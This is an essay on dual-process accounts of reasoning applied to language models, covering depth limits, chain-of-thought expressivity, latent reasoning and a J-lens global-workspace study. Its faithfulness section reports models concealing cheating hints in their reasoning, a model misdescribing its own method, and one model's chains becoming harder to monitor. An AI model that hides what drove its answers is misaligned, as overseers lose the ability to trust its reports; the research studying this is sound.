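The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber deny that there are two systems. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their position as holding that reasoning is itself intuitive inference, applied to reasons. On this view, someone may work out 17 × 24 in several steps, but sees intuitively that 340 + 68 is a good reason to answer 408.

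A puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 makes this view more plausible. If people needed an argument to show that each step of their reasoning follows from the one before, they would need another argument to show that the first argument works, and so on without end. They must therefore be able to accept some steps without argument.

Mercier and Sperber also think that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others with arguments and judging the arguments they make. This would explain why people are often uncritical of their own reasons. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 by asking people to give arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and later showing them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument. An inability to deliberate can't explain why they had accepted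 it earlier, because they could criticize it once they thought it came from another person.

Mercier and Sperber, like Sotala, treat slow thought as built from intuitive steps. But Sotala distinguishes deliberate thought by its use of working memory, whereas Mercier and Sperber distinguish reasoning by its subject matter, which is reasons. Their view explains well how people recognize a good reason. It explains less about why remembering digits makes a long calculation harder, and a theory still needs working memory or something like it to account for that.

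Chuma and colleagues apply the argument to language models, claiming that a model's written steps are more of the same text generation, not a System 2 that checks it. The description is accurate, since the same network writes the steps and the answer, but the conclusion doesn't distinguish models from people. If Mercier and Sperber are right, human reasoning is also more intuition rather than a separate system that checks it. A check can be useful even when it comes from the same source as the mistake, as long as it doesn't repeat the mistake.

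### Opposite labels for the same machines

In 2019 Bengio described all current deep learning as System 1. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time, can produce a chain of thought and do well on open-ended tasks. Better models only partly explain the change in label, since one of Roitman's examples is GPT-4, which Kambhampati and his colleagues were testing when they described language models as a giant imitation of System 1.

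Roitman uses the term System 1 only for what he calls decision models, which turn an input into a label, score or probability in one forward pass or a few. A company might use one to filter spam, choose a tool for an AI agent, or rate the urgency of a customer's complaint. Roitman estimates that these models can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a typical language model takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision.

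He also wants these models to be well calibrated, so that about 70% of the emails a model rates as 70% likely to be spam are spam. Estimating such a probability by asking a language model the same yes-or-no question many times would be wasteful, since by Roitman's formula an estimate accurate to within five percentage points could take 385 repetitions. But a developer with access to the network's output can often read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a single pass. Roitman replies that language models learn these probabilities to predict text, so they can be a poor guide to how often a decision will be right. The models therefore differ partly in how they are trained, not only in how many passes they need.

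Researchers who use the two labels may be describing very different properties. Suppose a language model immediately answers the bat-and-ball problem with "5 cents" without writing any steps.

| Source of the label | What the label depends on | Label for "5 cents" |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio in 2019 | Whether the technology can handle unfamiliar situations | System 1 |
| Halimeh and colleagues | Whether the reasoning setting is on | System 1 |
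| *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* | Whether the answer is correct or merely intuitive | System 2 |
| Roitman | Whether the model is built to write text one token at a time | System 2 |

All four descriptions of the model could be accurate, but none shows whether it used anything like working memory. Roitman's label is ambiguous even by his own definition, because a decision model may use a few forward passes and producing "5 cents" takes only a few. He says he uses the names as an analogy for how models compute, without claiming that the models think as people do. For that purpose, "single-pass" would be clearer than "System 1".

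### Measures that could replace the pair

Researchers could instead report separately how many steps a process takes, how much memory it uses, how far anyone can control it, and how accurately the person or model can describe it. These ideas are familiar, which is an advantage because the field already has too many terms. Güss and Powell describe those terms as old wine in a new bottle and urge researchers to think carefully before adding more.

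| Measure | How to estimate it in people | How to estimate it in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Time taken, and accuracy at different deadlines | Number of forward passes, and layers in each pass |
| Memory use | Accuracy lost while remembering something else | Accuracy lost when researchers remove earlier written steps |
| Control | Whether people can stop or change the process when asked | Whether instructions or settings stop or change it |
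| Accessibility to report | Whether people's explanations mention what influenced them | Whether the model's explanations mention what influenced it |

These measurements are all imperfect. Time is a rough guide to the number of steps, since a person may pause without making progress. In a language model, each forward pass includes many layers of computation, so a single pass is not a single step of thought. Removing written steps may also worsen a model's answers for reasons unrelated to memory.

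The separate measures would still describe cases that the two labels fit badly. A person who thinks of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem takes few steps and uses little memory. They can't prevent the answer from occurring to them, but they can often report the subtraction behind it. Someone who immediately thinks of 5 cents may be just as fast but much less able to explain their answer. A spam filter can give a well-calibrated probability in a single pass without being able to report any reasons.

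If the four measures rose and fell together across many tasks, the two-system picture would be a reasonable summary. Melnikoff and Bargh would expect them not to, and in some pairs one measure clearly can be high while the other is low. Counting to 1,000, for instance, takes 1,000 steps but requires remembering only the current number. Researchers can study such cases more easily in a language model than in a person, because they can let the model write hundreds of steps while deleting all but the latest.

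## How much a model can work out without writing its steps

The number of steps is the easiest of these four measures to study in a language model, because developers choose how many layers it has and can allow or forbid written steps. It is also the first point on which the three views lead to different expectations. If deliberate thought is reflexive thought run for longer, the same network should be able to solve harder problems by taking more steps. If deliberation needs new structure, there should be problems on which extra steps of the same kind don't help. And if thought doesn't divide into two systems, the problems that take many steps need not be the ones people find effortful.

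### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer works on the output of the layer below it, so a network with 50 layers can do at most 50 successive rounds of work in a forward pass. A longer question gives each round more to work on but doesn't add rounds.

Not writing out the steps could be a problem whenever each step depends on the one before. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of working out where an object ended up after a long series of swaps described in a text. Suppose five identical cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under E, and the text describes swapping the cups many times.

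| Instruction | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the cups in places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap the cups in places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap the cups in places 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

The ball is now in third place. Someone who writes down the order after each swap can follow a list of any length, because each new line depends only on the line above it and one instruction.

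It is much harder to read the whole list and answer at once. With two cups, the shortcut is to count the swaps, since the ball has changed places only if the number is odd. Counting isn't enough with five cups, because the order of the swaps matters. For example, doing the first two swaps in the opposite order gives E B A D C instead of C B E D A. Order also matters with three or four cups, but those problems can be split into a few stages that need only counting. The five-cup problem can't be split this way, for the same reason that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula like the quadratic formula.

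A solver can work faster than one swap at a time by combining neighboring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for about 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Computer scientists call the class of problems that can be solved this way NC1. The number of rounds these problems need grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A smaller class, TC0, contains problems that take a fixed number of rounds however long the input is, if each round can include counting across the whole input.

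*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC0. The five-cup problem is as hard as anything in NC1, because any other problem in that class can be converted into one about rearranging five objects (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, 2025). So if TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length without writing its steps. Most computer scientists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

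The limit holds without this assumption if the network stores every number with a fixed number of digits, as real networks do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without written steps, such a network can solve only problems in a still smaller class, AC0. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 doesn't even include telling whether a long list has an odd or even number of swaps. Merrill and his coauthors prefer to let the number of digits grow slowly with the length of the input, because a network with fixed digits can't spread its attention evenly over a very long text.

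In either form, the limit is about handling lists however long they get, and it implies little about short ones. If combining two rearrangements took four layers, a 100-layer network could do 25 rounds of combining, enough for more than 30 million swaps. A large model that loses track after ten swaps is failing for some other reason, perhaps because it never learned the faster method in training.

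### What written steps add

A model that writes down the order of the cups gets another forward pass with each token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens before its answer, where t can depend on the input's length, n. They proved that

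TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. SPACE(t + log n) contains those it can solve with about t + log n cells of memory, where n is the length of the input. A transformer that writes about t tokens can solve every problem in TIME(t), because it can imitate a Turing machine by writing about one token per step. All the problems it can solve this way lie within SPACE(t + log n), which limits what the tokens can achieve.

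| Tokens written | For n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | The five cups, and any other task of tracking a fixed set of possible states |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that is also a fixed power of n |

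Merrill and Sabharwal found no reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of tokens would help, so a chain of thought that is very short relative to its question may add almost nothing. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* has a similar result for networks that store numbers with a fixed number of digits. In these networks, t written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit of t logic gates can. Both results show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find one. Merrill and Sabharwal's result also relies on small changes to the usual network design.

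*Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (Riedmiller, 2025) uses complexity theory to argue that neural networks are a System 1 and need to work with a separate System 2, which the thesis identifies with symbolic systems. The limit on what a network can compute in a single pass supports the claim that it needs something more. But in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the same network only needs to run more times and have somewhere to write. That favors the view that deliberate thought is reflexive thought run for longer, though the number of steps can determine whether a problem is solvable at all.

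### Measuring the limit

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on lists of rearrangements of five objects. There were 60 possible answers, so a guess had a 1.7% chance of being right. Models that had learned to write the running result after each rearrangement were right every time, even on the longest lists of 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

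Other models had to answer without writing any steps. With two layers they could follow about the first 8 rearrangements in a list, with four layers about 30, and with eight layers about 110. They followed more than one rearrangement per layer, and doubling the layers almost quadrupled the total.

He and colleagues also trained models to write the running result only at intervals, and these models did no better than guessing. The theory doesn't require this failure. A four-layer network can evidently combine several rearrangements in one pass, so it should be able to skip some of the written results. The models probably failed to learn a method they could have carried out.

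The study also tested larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3 series, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It gave them the problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With just four rotations, the largest model was right 62% of the time with its full chain of thought, and no model exceeded 3% without one. The models had enough layers for the task, so their low scores without a chain are not strong evidence for the depth limit. Two-layer networks trained for the task could follow eight rearrangements, and without a chain the Qwen3 models did equally badly on two easier versions of the problem, which a network of fixed depth can solve in theory.

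Nobody knows how much a model can work out on ordinary math problems without writing its steps. When filler replaced their chain of thought, four reasoning models scored 52 to 60 percentage points lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. They still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest model did best. The drop was about the same across model sizes, so larger models could solve more problems without written steps but still benefited about as much from writing them.

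*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes a related test using video. Models had to track one of three identical-looking objects, such as a cup with a ball under it, through five swaps. All the existing models tested, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, did about as well as guessing. Most could find the ball when there were no swaps, but their accuracy dropped sharply after just one. They also failed with two cups, where counting the swaps is enough, so depth was again not the obstacle. Some models reasoned correctly about swaps that had never happened. After Liu and Lee trained one model to write out the path of the objects, it was right more than 90% of the time.

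People can follow the cups in a shell game with little conscious effort, by keeping their eyes on the right one. Psychologists would call this closer to reflexive than to deliberate thought, although it takes many steps in sequence. Most people need working memory to multiply 17 by 24, but multiplying two numbers of any length is in TC0, so a network of fixed depth could do it in one pass. This is consistent with the small version of GPT-2 that learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps. The boundary that theorists have found therefore doesn't match the one between reflexive and deliberate thought in people. Those who reject the two-system picture would expect such mismatches. However, a person watching the game also has an advantage, because the swaps arrive one at a time and the brain can update its answer after each one.

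### Joining facts silently

Many questions require a model to combine two or three facts. For example, to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model needs to know that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question. To answer it immediately, a model must find the 86 in its earlier layers and use it in later ones.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has silently joined two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because those words often appear near her name. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the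 training text. On the remaining questions, the best models silently joined the facts about 80% of the time when the linking fact was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoided such shortcuts by using invented facts. The researchers trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on facts about 693 fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training also included the two-hop question of where the first person's spouse was born. The researchers then asked this question about the other 243. The models could recall each fact and usually answered correctly when they wrote out the steps, but their immediate answers were no better than chance.

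A network might fail because it has stored the facts in the wrong order. If the marriage is in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the network finds Hay's name too late to look up the city. But if facts were spread across layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in one model by training the marriages into its lower layers and the birthplaces into the layers above, and the model still could not join the facts.

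The first version of the paper, titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, emphasized this failure. The 2025 revision describes conditions under which models can join facts in a single pass. They could join two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, and they could join an invented fact to one learned in pre-training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language.

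Joining facts without writing the steps also takes more resources as the number of facts grows. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small networks from scratch on questions that required two, three or four facts. The networks learned to answer in one pass, but the layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of facts, and the training data grew exponentially. If a third fact multiplied the data by ten, for instance, a fourth would multiply it by ten again. Training in a planned order reduced the need for data but didn't eliminate it.

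Writing out the steps should avoid much of this burden, because the network can use the same layers for every fact instead of needing a copy of its knowledge at each depth. Goyal and Bengio wanted to build such reuse into networks, and a chain of thought provides some of it without a new design. The result also implies a limit on how far reflexes can replace deliberation, since a network that can learn to skip a few steps may never see enough examples to learn to skip many.

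Newer models are better at joining facts. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested models on questions like the one about Tesla. Answering immediately, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. The three-hop scores are close to the squares of the two-hop scores (about 10% and 36%), which is what we would expect if each join succeeded independently.

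Researchers also measure what a model can do without writing its steps by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks the model gets right half the time. An earlier study had found that this horizon doubled every 182 days for software tasks when models used a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the horizon without a chain of thought was growing about half as fast. Redwood's researchers attributed most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

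GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, seems to have broken that pattern. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon without written steps at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers' median forecast had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the top score on their tests, but Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need steps in sequence, such as looking up a chain of facts. More layers, better training or a different design could each explain this, and the scores aren't enough to tell which. A long horizon also doesn't prove that a model takes many silent steps, since it may remember something that a person would have to work out.

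### Models that loop

A model can take more steps without writing them if some of its internal results go back in as input. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the steps exist only as activations. One attraction is that activations can carry more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, whereas the activations behind that choice consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also lists less computation and the possibility of keeping several lines of reasoning open at once as advantages.

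Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced one of the best-known methods, Coconut, in 2024. Their model used the activations from its last layer directly as its next input, without first choosing a token. They first trained it with written steps, then gradually replaced those with silent ones. A small GPT-2 trained this way solved 34% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 43% for written steps and 17% for immediate answers. On a puzzle that required finding a path through made-up categories, Coconut scored 97% and written steps 78%. The looping can't fully explain the puzzle result, because a model without the loop, trained by removing its written steps, scored 98%.

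Other models repeat some of their layers. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model with 3.5 billion parameters that let the user choose how many times to run the same few layers. Its scores improved with more repetitions, but levelled off sooner on easy questions than on hard ones. The same year, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues found that, on several reasoning tasks, repeating a small block of layers worked nearly as well as running the same total number of separate layers. Both results suggest that performance often depends on how many layers run in sequence, even when they are the same layers repeated.

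He and colleagues point out that a model that takes a fixed number of silent steps has the same kind of depth limit as a single pass, so looping alone does not remove the limit. For example, a model that always repeats a four-layer block 32 times in effect has 128 layers in that part. A model can escape the limit only if the number of repetitions grows with the question, as the length of a chain of thought can.

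The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025, looked like a success for added structure. It had only 27 million parameters, split between a slow-updating module for planning and a fast-updating one for detailed work. Its developers based this split on the brain and reported a score of about 40% on ARC, Chollet's colored-grid test.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, confirmed a score of 32% on its private puzzles and then investigated what had produced it. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed performance by only about five percentage points, while letting the model revise its answer once added 13 points. The model had also trained on the example grids that come with each test puzzle. When it trained on those alone, it scored 31% on the public puzzles instead of 41%, so most of its ability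 was specific to the puzzles it was about to solve. Later in 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung replaced the two modules with a single, even smaller network that revised its answer repeatedly and scored higher.

These experiments suggest that repetition matters more than the brain-inspired division, at least for ARC. But a loop that feeds an answer back for revision is also structure that engineers added. Supporters of added structure can fairly say they were right to want more than a single pass, even if the useful addition was simpler than most of them had proposed.

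### Whether the silent steps are really steps

A model with room for several silent steps may not use them to work through a problem. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this in small networks trained with CODI, a method that teaches a model to reach in six silent steps the result it would otherwise write out. The task was to go through a list of numbers, each time multiplying the running result by the next number, adding 1, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50. For the list 3, 4, 7, the running result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and then 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which leaves a remainder of 42.

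Liang and Pan decoded the activations to see whether intermediate results such as the 13 appeared before the answer. These results did appear when the task had two or three operations. With four or more, the researchers could reliably find only the last one or two intermediate results, so the model wasn't carrying out the whole calculation in order.

The model could often skip the earlier steps because each result was the remainder after division by 50. For example, if a step multiplies the running result by 25 and adds 1, the next result is 1 when the previous one was even and 26 when it was odd. Nothing else about the earlier numbers affects the answer, so a model can often work it out from the end of the list. When the researchers divided by a prime number instead, a step lost information about the earlier numbers only if its multiplier was zero. The model's accuracy fell, and the intermediate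 results largely disappeared from its activations.

They also tested which silent steps affected the answer. In the two-operation task, they changed the second number in the list and then restored the original activations at different points. Restoring them at the marker just before the silent steps could recover the right answer every time, but restoring them at the later steps had no effect. The model had done the relevant computation early and made little use of the remaining steps.

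These networks were very small, and larger ones might behave differently. But the results count against a simple version of the view that deliberation is reflexive thought run for longer, because the networks had extra time and didn't learn to use it well. Written steps may work better because each token is a definite choice that later passes can read exactly. Goyal and Bengio thought that attention lacked a way to make firm choices, and writing may supply one. Written steps may also help because training can correct each one separately, while unwritten steps usually get feedback only on their final result. Balesni and colleagues tried to give feedback on the unwritten step for their invented couples by training a middle layer to represent the spouse's name, but the model still couldn't say where the spouse was born.

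## Whether a model's deliberation can be observed

Liang and Pan had to decode a network's activations to find out whether its silent steps did any useful computation. Anyone can read a chain of thought, which should make it much easier to study, but it may leave out some of what influenced the answer, as people's explanations of their choices often do. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

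### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness resembles Maier's experiment with the swinging cord. Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models this way in 2025. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. Others invited the model to cheat, such as by saying that someone had obtained the answer without permission. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. For the hints that involved cheating, the figures were 20% and 29%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that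 mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

A chain of thought can omit something that decided the answer. But a model can follow a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion, without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that researchers should separate chains that justify an answer from chains that compute it. They made earlier tests harder, so that models had to work through the hint to use it, and the models then showed this reasoning in their chains. For instance, a hint that consists of a long sum is useless to a model that can't do the sum without writing it down.

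### Changing the chain

Researchers can also alter a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them. On some sets of questions the models nearly always gave the same answer, and on others they often changed it.

The last part of a reasoning chain often makes little difference to the answer. Siddharth Boppana and colleagues reported in 2026 that they could often read a reasoning model's final answer from its activations long before the text gave any sign of it. Stopping the model once its answer seemed settled cut up to 80% of the tokens on fairly easy general-knowledge questions with about the same accuracy, but only about 30% on difficult science questions. They also found that the model's written changes of direction were at least partly genuine, since they tended to occur in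 chains where its internal answer had shifted.

A reasoning step may be useful even if removing it wouldn't change the answer. Someone who works out that 17 × 24 is 408 and then checks the calculation will usually get the same answer, and in those cases deleting the check would change nothing. The check was still worth doing because it could have caught a mistake.

On other problems the model needs its written steps, as He and colleagues found when they replaced them with filler. A model that needs these steps to reach an answer can conceal much less of how it got there. This becomes less true as models learn to do more in a single forward pass. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor.

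Even a faithful chain of thought omits much of the model's computation. When a model writes "2x = 0.10", the text shows a step in its working but not what happened inside the forward passes that produced it. If anything in those passes corresponds to deliberate thought, researchers have to look for it in the activations.

### A theory of what the brain makes available

The most detailed search of this kind started from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and which Goyal and Bengio had also drawn on. In this theory, the brain has specialized processors that resemble Fodor's modules, and most of what they do remains unconscious. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace and reaches all the processors.

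Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long connections across the brain, especially in frontal and parietal areas. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of such a workspace that experimenters can measure. One is ignition. About a quarter of a second after a picture or sound, brain activity either surges and spreads widely or dies away, and the same faint stimulus can produce either result on different occasions. The other is a narrow capacity, which explains why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

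The theory doesn't mention System 2, but its workspace has much in common with the working memory in Evans and Stanovich's definition.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar store in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with the fact that people can usually put conscious thoughts into words, the property that is easiest to define in a language model. For each token in the vocabulary, they wanted to find the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later.

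Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, first computes a table of numbers for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations in layer ℓ at token t, and h(final, t′) is the list in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative gives how much each number in the last layer would change if each number in layer ℓ changed slightly. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts because a pattern might lead to a certain word in one text by accident, and they wanted patterns that tend to lead to it in general.

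To read a layer, they apply the table to its activations h and then use the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax [ W × norm( J(ℓ) h ) ]

W is the table the model normally uses to turn its last activations into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write at some point.

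Suppose a layer has only three activations, with (1, 0, 0) as the pattern for "spider" and (0, 1, 0) as the pattern for "ant". If the activations are (2, 1, 5), "spider" scores 2 and "ant" scores 1. With only these two words and no rescaling, softmax converts these scores to 73% and 27%. The researchers can also swap the words by exchanging the 2 and the 1, which makes the activations (1, 2, 5). The 5, which represents everything else in the layer, stays the same.

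Typically, about 25 of these word patterns are clearly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these patterns. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The same units also carry everything else, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network.

The lens gives meaningful words only from about a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the token the model is about to write.

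### Reporting and holding a thought

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was high on the J-lens list. When they swapped the soccer and rugby patterns, the model answered "Rugby".

Some success was expected, since the lens selects patterns for their effect on words. As a harder test, the researchers checked whether other activity that represents the same thing would work equally well. They recorded the model's activations when it was about to talk about each item and split them into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

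The J-space therefore determines what the model reports, but the model's account of its own methods can still be inaccurate. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier work at Anthropic in which a model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but explained that it had carried the one, as taught in school.

People can also deliberately keep something in mind while doing something else. To test whether the model could do this, the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the list in several layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. The copied text was the same in both cases.

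Telling the model to ignore a topic made the topic less prominent than telling the model to concentrate on it, but more prominent than not mentioning it. People who try not to think about a white bear have the same difficulty. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that just mentioning a topic could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Some of what looks like deliberate control may therefore be a reaction to a word in the prompt. The arithmetic is better evidence of deliberate control, since the prompt contains neither "nine" nor "seven".

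A different experiment avoids this problem by never naming the topic. The model read the same passage after being asked either for the next word, which had to be an adjective, or for that word's part of speech. It answered both questions correctly, but "adjective" appeared in the J-space only after the second. The model evidently used the same fact both times but made it available as a word only when the task required it.

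### Changing a thought partway through

Deliberate thought has to use intermediate results as well as hold them. One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this changed the answer to match the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

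The pattern for "spider" might contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate idea worked best at a point about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer did, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

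They also repeated the comparison between the J-space and the remainder, this time using activity that represented the unspoken intermediate idea.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The word patterns from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the full representation | 59% | 61% |
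| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The bottom two rows show that the remainder had some influence on two-step questions, but mostly because later layers used it to put the idea back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, little of the effect was left.

The evidence is more limited for longer calculations. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of its list in that order in successively later layers. Further tests by Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the layers where each number appeared were the ones that mattered for computing it. But this calculation has only three operations, and in the small networks that Liang and Pan studied, such a sequence broke down with four or more.

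The model also plans ahead. After "The soldier marched into the night," it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was in the J-space at the start of the second line. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

A workspace should let many processes use the same item. The researchers tested this by making the same swap, such as replacing France with China, on prompts that asked for different facts, such as the capital, language and continent. When the swap succeeded, the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent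 them there in a way that doesn't match single words.

### What happens without the J-space

The most direct evidence for a division between reflexive and deliberate processing comes from giving the model the same information for different purposes. The researchers showed it eight passages, swapped the word pattern for each passage's language, for example Spanish for French, and then compared four tasks.

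| Task on a Spanish passage | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

All four tasks require the model to know the language, but only naming it and reasoning about it depended on the J-space. Another experiment tested line length, which a model has to track to know where to break the next line. The length was absent from the J-space while the model was just continuing the text, and changing the J-space patterns for numbers didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length, it appeared in the J-space, and changing it from the forties to the sixties turned the answer "46" into "65".

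These results fit badly with the habit of calling a model's immediate answer System 1 and its written reasoning System 2, because both kinds of processing occur within single forward passes. The results also give some support to people who deny that thought has two separate systems, since the same network, and even the same units, do both kinds of processing. But the two kinds are not interchangeable, because only one depends on the J-space.

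Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more generally. At each token, they removed the ten most active word patterns across a band of layers, except for words the model was likely to write next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less.

The researchers tried this on 14 tasks. The model did about as well as before at judging whether a review was positive, finding answers in a passage, choosing the odd one out and answering multiple-choice exam questions. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. In its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

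It is too sweeping to say that only deliberate tasks need the J-space. Exam questions can be hard for people, yet the model still answered them without it, and did worse on trivia questions, many of which only require remembering a fact. The tasks it could still do mostly involve choosing from options or copying from a text, while the tasks it did worse on require producing something that isn't in the input. The J-space may therefore matter as much for producing content as for deliberating. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could count as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, but that definition would make it true by convention that only deliberate tasks need it. They also acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

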